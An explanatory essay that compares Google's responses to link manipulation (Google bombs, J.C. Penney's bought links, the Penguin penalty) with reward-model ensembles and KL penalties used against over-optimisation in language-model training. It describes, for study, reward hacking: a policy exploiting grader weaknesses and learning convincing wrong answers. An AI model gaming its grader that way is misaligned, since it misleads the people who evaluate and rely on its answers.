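# What search engines' response to link manipulation shows about reward-model ensembles

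## How links rank pages and how reward models train language models

A web search engine has to rank millions of pages without anyone reading them, so it computes a score for each page. Similarly, a company that trains a language model can't pay people to read every answer, so it computes a score for each answer and trains the model to score well. Both scores stand in for quality, which is too expensive to measure directly, and both can rise without any improvement in quality. People who want visitors manufacture links to their pages, and language models drift towards long or flattering answers because such answers tend to score well.

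Google has dealt with link manipulation for more than twenty years. It once gave great weight to the words in links, and when people exploited that, it added more signals (measured quantities that a search engine uses to rank pages), detectors, and penalties for manipulated links. Some AI researchers propose a similar-looking approach for language models, in which several graders score each answer instead of one, and a penalty grows as training pushes the model too far toward high scores. How much reassurance Google's experience offers depends on how closely the two mechanisms match.

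### PageRank and anchor text

Early search engines such as AltaVista, which launched in 1995, ranked pages mainly by how well their words matched the query. Website owners exploited this by stuffing their pages with repeated keywords and hidden text. In *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes (2024) treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

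Links offered evidence from outside the page. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described the first version of Google in 1998, and its best-known component was PageRank. A page gets a high PageRank when pages with a high PageRank link to it. Each page divides its own score equally among the pages it links to, so that for a page A with links from pages T₁ to Tₙ,

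$$PR(A) = (1-d) + d\left(\frac{PR(T_1)}{C(T_1)} + \dots + \frac{PR(T_n)}{C(T_n)}\right)$$

where C(T) is the number of links leaving page T and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A page with a score of 4 and two outgoing links adds 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 to each page it links to. With forty outgoing links it would add only 0.085. The definition is circular, since every score depends on other scores, but a computer can repeat the calculation until the numbers settle. Brin and Page also gave an intuitive reading: imagine someone who clicks on links at random and occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. PageRank measures how often this surfer lands on each page.

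A page's PageRank is the same for every query, so the engine also needs evidence of each page's topic. One source is anchor text, the clickable words of a link. Most search engines of the time associated those words with the page that contained the link, and Google also associated them with the page it pointed to. Brin and Page did this mainly because anchors "often provide more accurate descriptions of web pages than the pages themselves". Anchors also exist for things with no text of their own, such as images and programs, and for pages that the engine has not downloaded yet. In their sample search for "bill clinton", Google had found the top result from link text alone and had never downloaded the page, so the result had no title.

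Anchor text is also attractive because other people write it, a point Brin and Page left mostly implicit. They complained that site owners abused any text that visitors could not see to mislead search engines. A site owner can write anything on their own page but has to get someone else to link to it, which offers real protection as long as links from strangers are hard to get. Google bombs exploited this dependence on strangers. They were campaigns of links with the same anchor text, meant to make someone else's page rank for that phrase.

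The 1998 design already had some defences. Google gave each kind of match (in the title, anchor text, large type and so on) its own weight. Repeated matches added less and less to the score, and beyond a certain count they added nothing. Google then combined the result with PageRank. Brin and Page wanted no single factor to have too much influence.

### From pairs of answers to a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a score (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

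The training data are comparisons, because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. When a user asked who the South African president was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another replied that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggested checking a current source. The user preferred the second answer.

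The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently scores one answer 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose the first answer 82% of the time. If the annotator chose the first answer, the training loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20, and the scores barely change. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is about 1.70, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Repeating this over many thousands of pairs produces the trained reward model.

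Two features of this procedure matter for ensembles, where developers combine the scores of several graders into one. First, only differences between scores count, so 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the data exactly as well as 2.0 and 0.5. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the median or minimum of several reward models' scores is therefore meaningless unless the scores are first put on a common scale, and they added a term to the training loss that pulls the scores towards zero. Second, the data doesn't record why one answer was preferred. The preferred answer about South Africa named a different person from its rival, but it was also longer and more cautious in tone. That single comparison doesn't show which difference led to the preference. The network can separate them only if the dataset also contains enough short correct answers and long wrong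 ones, and reward models trained on the same dataset will share whatever confusion remains.

Reward models are now only one part of the later stages of training, which Lambert divides into imitation of example answers, preference training (which uses reward models), and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. "Grader" here means anything that scores answers for training, including such a program or a language model prompted to act as a judge. Changing the type of grader changes the flaws that a model can exploit but does not eliminate them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that an AI judge passes on its own blind spots, and that a program which checks only the final answer will reward a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation.

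### Two ways to use the score

The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the language model, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model itself doesn't change. A larger n means more selection pressure, which researchers measure by the KL distance, or how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n, this distance is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. That limit is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000, so the distance grows slowly even when n grows fast.

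Reinforcement learning changes the model. The language model under training, called the policy, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

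Here ρ is the distribution of prompts, π is the policy, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started as. The first term is the average score, and the second is the KL penalty, whose weight is set by the coefficient β. The KL distance averages the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's over the policy's own answers. If the policy gives an answer ten times as often as the reference model did, the log-ratio for that answer is ln 10, about 2.3. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect and, as Liu and colleagues explain, a policy that drifts too far may exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

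The objective's exact solution is a policy that gives each answer with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). A small β lets small differences in score outweigh the original model's probabilities.

### Over-optimisation

A proxy is a score that developers optimise in place of the thing they care about. Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy so far that true quality stops rising or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) helped establish the term in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for an enormous number of human judgements, they used the scores of one large reward model, the gold reward model, as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies. When they optimised against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

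A toy case shows how this happens. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a model with three possible answers, which it gives with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% some spurious feature. For concreteness, let the spurious feature be 0 for the two common answers and 1 for the rare bad one. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score. Putting these numbers into the formula for the ideal policy gives:

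| Strength of optimisation | Answer 1 (good) | Answer 2 (fair) | Answer 3 (bad) | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate (β = 0.1) | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Strong (β = 0.02) | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward model looks fine on the original distribution because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third is rare. Moderate optimisation helps. With strong optimisation, the language model gives the third answer most of the time, and that is the one the reward model gets badly wrong. This failure isn't visible in the proxy column.

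An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to true quality plus a constant, which scores every answer wrongly but does no harm because it ranks them all correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation selects. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a proxy that reverses the order of the very best answers with one that reverses the order of the very worst. Over-optimisation came mainly from errors among the best answers, since optimisation moves the policy towards them. A reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will withstand optimisation.

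We also can't expect a better proxy to remove the problem completely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that if the policy can be any random mixture of behaviours, essentially no proxy is unhackable, apart from trivial cases such as a constant reward. An ensemble's combined score is also a proxy, so the theorem applies to it too. It therefore makes sense to judge an ensemble by how much optimisation it can take before quality suffers.

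### The argument by precedent

The case for optimism runs roughly as follows. Google depended heavily on a signal that outsiders could manipulate. It added other signals, penalised manipulation, and still runs a usable search engine. Language-model developers depend on a grader that the policy can exploit. They should add other graders and penalise over-optimisation, and can expect a similar result. The parts match like this:

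| Web search | Language-model training |
|---|---|
| Author of a page | Policy |
| Ranking signal, such as anchor text | Grader, such as a reward model |
| Additional signals | Ensemble of graders |
| Penalty for manipulated links | Penalty on over-optimisation |

The comparison in the last row, between link penalties and the KL penalty, is the weakest. A link penalty depends on a person or detector classifying particular links as manipulative, whereas the KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, whether the new answers are better or worse.

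For the precedent to carry over, four things would have to hold for graders as well:

1. The added graders must fail in different ways.
2. Limiting how much an answer can gain from a score must cost good answers little.
3. The optimiser must not be able to probe the grader freely.
4. Someone must be able to recognise a failure from outside and repair it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested combining several rewards by taking their average or minimum, but warned that some bad behaviours might fool all of them. Search engines have an advantage because their signals can come from different sources. A page's owner writes its words and other people write the anchor text, so faking one doesn't change the other. This advantage is limited, because PageRank and anchor text both come from links, and one bought link affects both. Reward models trained on the same comparisons, starting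 from similar language models, have much more in common than these signals do. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles help only with errors their members don't share.

Limiting a score does little harm when the top of its range carries little information. Google's original ranking function could taper its word counts because the fiftieth appearance of a word adds almost no information beyond the tenth. In the toy example, capping the score at 0.54 would work well. Even very strong optimisation would leave the bad answer at 4%, with a mean quality of 0.88. But this cap works only because 0.54 happens to be the score of the best answer. If a still better answer had scored 0.7, the cap would have removed any reason to prefer it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds that capping can't stop easy, ordinary cheats, such as a cleaning robot closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. The KL penalty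 has a similar drawback. It keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it also limits how much the policy can learn.

Search engines and reward models seem to differ most in how easily they can be probed. Google can keep its formula secret, although Deepak P and colleagues doubt that secrecy holds up against a large number of intelligent adversaries. As an alternative, they mention using a proxy whose inputs the adversaries can barely control. Still, a page's author has to change something, wait, and then look at a ranking that may have moved for other reasons. A policy in training immediately gets a score for every answer it produces, and the training algorithm uses that score to change what the policy produces next, even if the reward model's weights are hidden.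 Best-of-n sampling probes the reward model just as directly, and Gao and colleagues ran it with up to 60,000 samples.

Page authors with clearer feedback might behave more like a policy. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated this over 20 rounds on six kinds of content. One language model ranked documents, and another rewrote some of the losing documents to resemble the winners. For all six kinds, resemblance to the winners became a worse guide to quality as judged by a third model, and the rank correlation fell by 0.07 on average. The researchers also tried rewriting towards random targets for three of the six, and there the drop was smaller or absent. The effect is modest, and average quality did not fall for every kind of content. The ranker never changed, and the simulated authors had a cleaner signal than real ones get, so *CHASE* is evidence that the quality of feedback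 matters and weak evidence about how fast real websites adapt.

Anyone who types a query can often see when a search has failed. Brin and Page had trusted users rate results, and used the saved ratings to see how a change to the ranking function would have affected earlier searches. A debugging mode displayed the numbers behind each result. Finding good weights was still "something of a black art", but each weight was attached to something an engineer could name. By contrast, a reward model's preference for long answers is spread over millions or billions of unlabeled parameters. Its failures can also be harder to notice, because a policy can learn to produce wrong answers that convince people, including those whose comparisons would go into the next reward model.

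## Google bombs and paid links: the reported cases

The best-known failures of Google's ranking were easy to see. Anyone who typed "miserable failure" into Google in December 2003 got President George W. Bush's official White House biography as the first result, although the phrase appeared nowhere on that page. The usual explanation, that Google relied too heavily on anchor text, holds up fairly well, but Google did not fix the problem by adding other signals, as is often claimed.

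### "Talentless hack"

The earliest cases may have been accidents. In the fall of 1999 a search for "more evil than Satan himself" returned Microsoft's home page. According to *Engineering Google Results to Make a Political Point* (2004), a New York Times article, Google denied any prank and attributed the result to Microsoft's many critics, who had supposedly all chosen the same words independently.

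A year later the Bush campaign's official store ranked first for a crude insult. Sullivan (2001), in *Bush's Dubious Victory At Google*, connected this to HugeDisk, a satirical magazine that had linked to the store with the insult as its anchor text. That one link seems to have been enough, though Google would confirm only that it had contributed. The store already had far more PageRank, from ordinary links unrelated to the joke, than any of the many pages relevant to the insult, so HugeDisk had to supply only the anchor text.

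Adam Mathes, a computer science student at Stanford, worked out how to produce the same effect deliberately. He had noticed that Google sometimes returned pages that didn't contain the search words, because links to those pages did. In a web column of April 6, 2001, he asked readers to link to the site of a friend, Andy Pressman, using the words "talentless hack". He warned that repeating the link on one page would do nothing, so the links had to come from many different sites. This was easy because many of his readers kept blogs. According to Byrne (2004), Pressman's site ranked first for the phrase within days and stayed there for at least eleven months. Mathes's own column was the top result by 2004.

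### "Miserable failure"

In late October 2003 George Johnston, a programmer who wrote a left-leaning blog, asked readers to link to Bush's biography with the words "Miserable Failure". Dick Gephardt, a Democratic presidential candidate, was using the phrase against Bush at the time. According to Snopes' *Miserable Failure* (2003), the biography reached second place in the last week of November. It reached first place soon afterwards. Johnston didn't know how many links this had taken. Danny Sullivan, the journalist who had covered the campaign-store case, estimated a few hundred at most in ClickZ's *Google's (and Inktomi's) Miserable Failure*. The Times reported that some other bombs may have needed only 20.

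So few links were enough because they had little competition. Fewer than 200,000 pages matched "miserable failure", when Google's index held more than 3 billion pages, according to the Sun Journal. Craig Silverstein, Google's director of technology, doubted that anyone could do the same to a query like "I.B.M.", which has an obvious right answer. Byrne explains that a bomber would have to outweigh the links a large company already has from many important pages, nearly all with its name in the anchor text.

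A phrase is hard to bomb when many people already use it as anchor text for some other page, so even common words can be bombed if few people link with them. Search Engine Watch's *Variation on a Theme* reported that Bush's biography also ranked first for "failure" and for "miserable", which appear on a vast number of pages. But "failure" has no official site, and people rarely use that word alone as anchor text.

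Other search engines had the same weakness. In early 2004, Inktomi also ranked the biography first, while Teoma, which analysed links in its own way, did not. Sullivan checked again in September 2005 and reported the results in Search Engine Watch's *Googlebombing Now A "Prank" And Not Web's Opinion, Says Google*. The last column of the table comes from Search Engine Land's *This day in search marketing history*, which looks back at the days after Google's 2007 fix.

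| Search engine | "miserable failure", September 2005 | "failure", September 2005 | "miserable failure", after Google's fix in January 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1st | 1st | Gone from the top results |
| Yahoo | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Ask | 1st | Absent | 2nd |
| Microsoft | 9th | 2nd | 1st |

Different companies built the four search engines, yet three of them made the same mistake for "miserable failure" in 2005. Their formulas differed, but all four used the same links. Averaging the four rankings would probably have left George W. Bush's biography near the top. It would have helped somewhat more for "failure", where Ask disagreed with the rest. Averaging the scores of an ensemble of graders also fails to remove errors that the graders share.

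### Google changes its position

At first Google defended the results. When Sullivan asked about the campaign store in December 2000, Silverstein replied that Google weighted all its data to give mostly good results, that "nothing is foolproof", and that such examples helped the company tune its algorithms. Three years later Silverstein told the New York Times, "We just reflect the opinion on the Web," and said that the "miserable failure" prank did not hurt users because it did not displace any clearly legitimate page.

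Sullivan disagreed on both points. He argued that a few hundred links represented only one opinion among many on the web, and that the prank was pushing down relevant pages. In three weeks, Gephardt's campaign site, an obvious place to learn about the slogan, had fallen from third to seventh, and an Atlantic article about his use of it from second to sixth. These ranking changes are better evidence than either side's view of what a search engine should reflect.

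By September 2005 Google had dropped the argument about opinion. In *Googlebombing 'failure'*, an official company post, Mayer (2005) called the bombs pranks that Google did not condone, but said the company was "reluctant to alter our results by hand". Users had been complaining that the result showed political bias, and Google ran an advertisement next to the results to explain them. AOL, whose search engine used Google's results, had removed the biography by hand.

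Sullivan suspected that Google might have stepped in sooner if someone had bought the same few hundred links. That seems plausible, because Google was already banning sites for commercial manipulation in 2004. Its tolerance of Google bombs was partly a choice, so how long "miserable failure" lasted is a poor measure of how hard it was to fix.

In January 2007, Google announced an algorithm that would minimise the effect of many Google bombs, so that searchers would typically see articles about the prank instead of its target. The announcement, *A quick word about Googlebombs* (Moulton and Carattini, 2007), put the number of well-known bombs at under a hundred. Google had given them low priority because they involved such unusual phrases, and it acted mainly because more and more people took the results for Google's own opinion. Moulton and Carattini had built the algorithm in their "20% time",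 the part of the week that Google let engineers spend on side projects.

### How the fix worked

Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, answered questions about the fix on his personal blog. In *Algorithm to reduce Googlebomb impact*, he wrote that if a day's queries were a pile of sand, the change would affect "less than a couple hundred grains". A case counted as a Google bomb only if the page's owner wouldn't want to rank for the phrase. At the time, a search for "french military victories" led to a parody page suggesting that the searcher had meant "defeats", but that didn't count because the parody's author was happy to rank first. The algorithm also left Adobe's page for "click here" alone, as a borderline case. The fix therefore excluded, by design, anyone who manipulated links to promote their own site, as nearly all commercial manipulators do.

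A Dutch bomb, "raar kapsel" ("weird hairdo"), stopped working although Cutts had never heard of it. This is the best evidence against some readers' suspicion that Google had just edited a list of famous phrases. But the algorithm missed some bombs. One reader reported that a well-known Polish bomb had stopped working while a very similar one still worked.

It is harder to tell whether the change hit innocent pages. Cutts had heard of no false positives, but many site owners wrote in to say their rankings had collapsed that week. He looked at several of their sites, found broken pages and copied articles, and attributed the drops to Google's near-daily ranking updates. That explanation may well be right, but no one outside Google could check it.

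Google never published the test it used to identify a bomb. Cutts said only that it came from better link analysis. Several readers guessed that the algorithm looked for pages where many incoming links used a phrase that the page itself did not. This guess fits what happened in April 2007, when the word "failure" briefly appeared on Bush's page and the page returned to the top of the results for that word. Sullivan concluded, in Search Engine Land's *Bush*, that using a bombed word on the target page overrode the fix.

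If the guess is right, Google used the page's text to check the anchor text rather than adding another number to a weighted sum. Google may have tried something similar before. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bomb-Squad Defuses Google Bombs* (2004) reported a theory that bombs now worked only when the page contained at least one word of the anchor text. But Bush's biography still ranked first for "miserable failure" when Mayer wrote fourteen months later, so any such change was partial or temporary.

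Cutts explained in January 2009 that the 2007 fix used one algorithm to detect bombs and another to reduce their effect. The second ran all the time, but the detection algorithm had to process the whole index, so Google ran it only five or six times in 2008. Runs were therefore two months or more apart on average, and a new bomb could work until the next one. Google didn't penalise the sites that took part in a bomb. The treatment was closer to devaluation, which stops manipulated links from counting, than to demotion, which lowers the ranking of a page or site for having them.

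Cutts gave this explanation because the fix had just failed in public. In 2006 the White House had redirected the address of Bush's biography to a page for whoever was president, so links to the old address led to Barack Obama's page once he took office. Search Engine Land's *Obama Is "Failure" At Google & "Miserable Failure" At Yahoo* reported that Obama's page ranked first on Google for "failure" on the morning of January 23, 2009. By late afternoon, after several newspapers had picked up the story, the page had disappeared from those results. Neither the White House page nor the links had changed, and Sullivan wondered how automatic the fix was.

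According to Cutts in *Detecting Googlebombs*, the detection run of December 2008 had not flagged "failure", possibly because the web's links and Google's crawling of them had changed. Someone outside the company spotted the error, and the publicity led Google to run the detector again in January. It caught both "failure" and "cheerful achievement", a new bomb that Obama's admirers had just created. Cutts insisted that nobody had changed a result by hand, and pointed out that Google had left "failure" alone after the December run. That is reasonable evidence that Google didn't override the detector, although Google would also have left "failure" alone if nobody there had noticed the problem.

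Variants also got through. One of Cutts's readers reported that "white house failure" and "failure in the white house" still returned Obama's page, as they had returned Bush's for two years. Those examples are weak because a White House page is a sensible result for a query containing "white house". In November 2009, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2009) reported a better example, Obama's page ranking first for "who is the failure".

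### J.C. Penney's bought links

Google bombs mostly hit phrases that no business cared about. Commercial phrases are harder to capture because many businesses compete for them, each with its own links, legitimate or not. Manipulating the results for these phrases therefore takes more links, and usually money. One commenter on Cutts's blog said that some acquaintances had tried to capture the Lithuanian word for beer but got no higher than fourth place.

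The best-known example is J.C. Penney, the American department store. *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search*, David Segal's February 2011 article in the New York Times, reported that the company had ranked at or near the top for "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs", "skinny jeans" and many other terms over the Christmas season. It ranked above Samsonite for "samsonite carry on luggage". Segal asked a search consultant to investigate, and the consultant found 2,015 pages that linked to Penney's page for dresses with anchor text such as "casual dresses" or "little black dress". Many of these pages were on sites unrelated to clothes. Penney denied having authorised the links and fired its search consulting firm.

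Segal also published the company's average position across 59 search terms:

| Date in 2011 | Average position | What Google was doing |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | 1.3 | Nothing yet |
| February 8 | 4 | Changing its ranking algorithm |
| February 10 | 52 | Had demoted the site by hand |

The algorithm change lowered Penney's results by about three places on average, and the manual demotion lowered them by about 48 more. Penney's page for living room furniture fell from first to 68th within two hours. Cutts told Segal that Google had caught the site breaking its rules three times before, most recently in November, and had lowered its results each time without checking later whether the violations continued. Google automated more of this work in 2012 with the Penguin update, which targeted manipulative links.

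The case also counts against Byrne's 2004 argument that Google could tell a bomb, which needs many people to join in independently, from a link farm, where one owner sets up many sites to link to a target. Bought links blur this distinction because a single buyer can get them from many unrelated sites.

### Did more signals solve the problem?

Google had combined several signals since its 1998 design, but the bombs still worked. By the time of the Penney case, a WNYC Studios radio programme put the total at links plus "another 200 factors", yet Penney had stayed at the top for about three months. Using many signals doesn't guarantee protection, because an attacker can pick a target that already does well on most of them and manipulate only the missing one. HugeDisk did this by accident with a single link.

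The 2007 fix was a special-purpose detector for fewer than a hundred known pranks and others like them, so it wasn't a case of diversification either. When a reader asked whether anchor text had stopped working, Cutts replied that the change affected only Google bombs. In language-model training, a filter for one known trick, with the reward model otherwise unchanged, would be a closer equivalent than an ensemble.

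Google's other signals probably helped keep the bombs small, as supporters of diversification can argue. Nobody managed to bomb "I.B.M.", but Byrne's explanation of why such names are safe involves only anchor text. So many people have honestly linked to IBM by name that their links outweigh whatever a prankster can add. The equivalent in reward modelling is collecting more comparisons about a type of answer, rather than adding a second reward model. The cases don't show how much of the protection came from other signals and how much from the number of honest links.

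Case reports can't settle that question, because they have no comparison group. Google changed its ranking almost daily, and nobody outside the company could see what a query would have returned if Google had used fewer signals. The reports also don't give a success rate, because failed bombs rarely made the news. But they are good evidence that a given manipulation worked, and of roughly how long it lasted and who noticed it.

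The reported cases are also a skewed sample of manipulation. People who set off Google bombs wanted an audience, so they announced their campaigns and gave out the exact phrase to search for. Link buyers kept quiet, and the full extent of Penney's links came to light only when a reporter hired someone to look for them. There is also no announcement when a language model drifts towards answers its grader overrates, so the Penney case is the closer parallel.

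## The penalty on manipulated links and its measured effects

Google demoted J.C. Penney by hand, and only after a reporter had started asking about its links. On April 24, 2012, Google announced an algorithm, soon named Penguin, that would automatically demote sites across the web for manipulation. Penguin is the closest thing in web search to a penalty on over-optimisation. For its first four years, it lowered the rankings of entire sites. In 2016 Google switched from demotion to devaluation, which mostly just stops manipulated links from counting. Several research groups outside Google measured search spam during these years. They found a great deal of it and saw spammers adapt quickly, but none of them could observe Google without the penalty.

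### What Penguin penalised

In Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012), Matt Cutts wrote that the change would lower the rankings of sites that broke Google's existing guidelines, for example through keyword stuffing or link schemes. One of his examples was a page of text "spun" beyond recognition, with outgoing links unrelated to its content. He did not name the signals, because that would help people game them. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Launches “Penguin Update” Targeting Webspam In Search Results*, some of these tricks were older than Google, and Google had fought them for years. Google hoped the change would help it detect them better.

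A month earlier Cutts had warned of a coming penalty for "over-optimization". On launch day he told Search Engine Land that this "wasn't the best description", because the target was spam and not search engine optimisation in general. Sites could still use approved methods as much as they liked to improve their rankings, such as including the words that searchers type or making pages load faster. But outsiders had difficulty telling these methods from spam. Cutts conceded in his own post that some affected sites might not look like spam to anyone without expertise or deep analysis.

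Google estimated that the first release noticeably changed 3.1% of searches in English, about 3% in German, Chinese and Arabic, and 5% in Polish, where spam was heavier. Panda, a 2011 change aimed at low-quality pages, had affected about 12%. Wikipedia's *Google Penguin* lists the later releases up to 2014:

| Release | Share of searches affected | Full months since previous release |
|---|---|---|
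| April 24, 2012 | 3.1% (English) | – |
| May 26, 2012 | Under 0.1% | 1 |
| October 5, 2012 | 0.3% | 4 |
| May 22, 2013 | 2.3% | 7 |
| October 4, 2013 | About 1% | 4 |
| October 17, 2014 | Under 1% (English) | 12 |
| September 2016 | Not given | 23 |

These percentages are Google's own, and they measure how much the results changed, not how much they improved. A small number could mean that little link spam was left or that the detector missed most of it. We also can't add the rows together, because several releases may have changed the same searches. The 2014 release used no new signals and only reran the existing test on newer data from the web.

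### What demotion cost

Penguin ran only occasionally, so a site it demoted stayed demoted until the next run, even if the owner had fixed everything. Sites demoted in October 2014 waited nearly two years for the next run, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time* (2016). The demotion also covered the whole site, so bad links to one page could lower the rankings of unrelated pages.

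A more basic problem was that site owners don't control who links to them. That lack of control had made links good evidence, but once Google began to punish sites for bad links, it also hurt innocent owners. A shop might be unable to remove links that a careless consultant had built years earlier. A competitor could also buy the worst links available and point them at the shop, a tactic known as negative SEO. It works like a Google bomb, except that the aim is to make the target disappear from the results.

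This worry had surfaced within about two weeks of the launch, when Search Engine Land ran a follow-up in which Google discussed both recovery and negative SEO. It's hard to know how often sabotage succeeded, partly because site owners who had bought bad links had reason to blame a rival.

In October 2012 Google released its disavow tool. A site owner uploads a list of pages or domains, and Google ignores links from them when it assesses the site. This gave innocent owners a remedy, but they had to notice the problem, go through what might be thousands of links, and guess which ones Google objected to. If they disavowed a good link by mistake, they lost its benefit. Until 2016, even an owner who got the list right had to wait for the next Penguin run to escape the demotion.

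A toy calculation shows why demotion invites sabotage. Suppose that a manipulative link costs 1 to place, brings its target a benefit of 5 if Google misses it, and costs the target 10 if Google catches it and demotes the site. Google catches half of these links. Suppose also that a rival gains whatever the target loses. The expected profit is then:

| | Demotion | Devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a link to your own site | 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −3.5 | 0.5 × 5 − 1 = +1.5 |
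| Planting a link to a rival's site | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 − 1 = +1.5 | −0.5 × 5 − 1 = −3.5 |

Under devaluation a planted link can only help the rival or do nothing, so there is no reason to plant one. The drawback is weaker deterrence, because the buyer risks only the price of the link. Write p for the chance of being caught, g for the benefit, d for the damage from a demotion and c for the cost. Demotion makes buying links unprofitable once

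$$p > \frac{g-c}{g+d},$$

which is 27% here. Devaluation does so only once p > 1 − c/g, or 80%. Google therefore needs a much better detector to get the same deterrence from devaluation.

However, a better detector doesn't solve the problem with demotion, because the more reliably Google catches bad links, the more reliably a saboteur can use them. Sabotage is worthwhile when p > (g + c)/(g + d), a threshold of 40% with these numbers. The only solution would be to identify who placed each link, but a link that a site bought for itself can look exactly like one that a rival planted.

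### From demotion to devaluation

In September 2016, Gary Illyes of Google's search ranking team announced that Penguin "now devalues spam" by adjusting rankings based on spam signals, and no longer affected the ranking of the whole site. Penguin's data would also refresh continuously, so the effects of a cleanup would usually show soon after Google next visited a site's pages. Illyes wrote that both changes had been among site owners' top requests.

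Google's wording was somewhat ambiguous. It told Search Engine Land that "more granular" meant Penguin now acted on something finer than whole sites, but not necessarily on single pages. Adjusting a ranking based on spam signals also isn't quite the same as ignoring a link, and Google could still demote sites by hand for unnatural links. The incentive for sabotage therefore shrank a great deal but probably didn't vanish.

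The choice had been easier with Google bombs in 2007, because demoting the White House for other people's links would have been absurd. With commercial links, Google first assumed that the site that benefited was responsible. This was usually a good guess, but a saboteur could exploit it.

The 2016 change had mixed effects on how much spammers could learn by experiment. Continuous updates gave them faster feedback, but a devalued link looks much like one that was never worth much, so it is a less clear sign than a demotion that Google has caught something. Google also said it would stop confirming Penguin updates, and it ended its published series of percentages by declining to give a share of affected searches, because the number would keep changing.

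In December 2022 Google extended this approach with SpamBrain, its machine-learned spam detector. Google said SpamBrain could now detect both sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on, and that sites would lose the credit from such links. Part of the link penalty therefore now depends on a model that, like a reward model, is learned from data. But in this role SpamBrain only determines which links count, and other parts of the system still rank the pages.

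### Counterfeit handbags and unlicensed pharmacies

Some of the most detailed outside measurements come from illegal trades, where there is little dispute about what counts as spam. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) studied shops selling counterfeit luxury goods. They collected Google's top 100 results for 1,600 search terms every day from November 2013 to July 2014. The terms fell into 16 groups, each based on a brand, such as Louis Vuitton, or a product, such as watches. They loaded each page both as a search engine's crawler and as an ordinary visitor, because spammers often show the crawler a page full of keywords and send the visitor to a shop, a trick called cloaking.

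The researchers found 2.7 million manipulated results, which led through about 27,000 intermediate sites to 7,484 shops. They used a classifier trained on hand-labelled pages to trace 58% of these results to 52 campaigns. In the five worst groups, manipulated results peaked at 31% to 42% of the top 100. In 15 of the 16 groups, the peak share was lower in the top ten than in the top 100. The researchers chose search terms that they knew spammers were targeting, so these figures don't describe Google searches in general.

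To find out whether spam paid, Wang and colleagues tracked these shops' order numbers, which were consecutive. If a test order gets number 500 and another a week later gets 620, customers created at most 119 orders in between. The team placed 1,408 test orders at 290 shops, stopping before payment. Orders tended to rise and fall with the number of manipulated search results. For the largest campaign, which the researchers called KEY, both dropped sharply in December 2013. Most of its pages had fallen out of the top 100 results, and Google had labelled half of the rest as hacked.

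The KEY campaign is the study's best evidence that losing rankings hurts a spammer, but it isn't clear that Google caused the loss, since the campaign may have stopped trying. Another campaign had almost nothing in the top ten for most of March 2014, but it still had hundreds of lower-ranked results and its orders stayed high, so pushing spam off the first page was apparently not enough to cut orders in that case.

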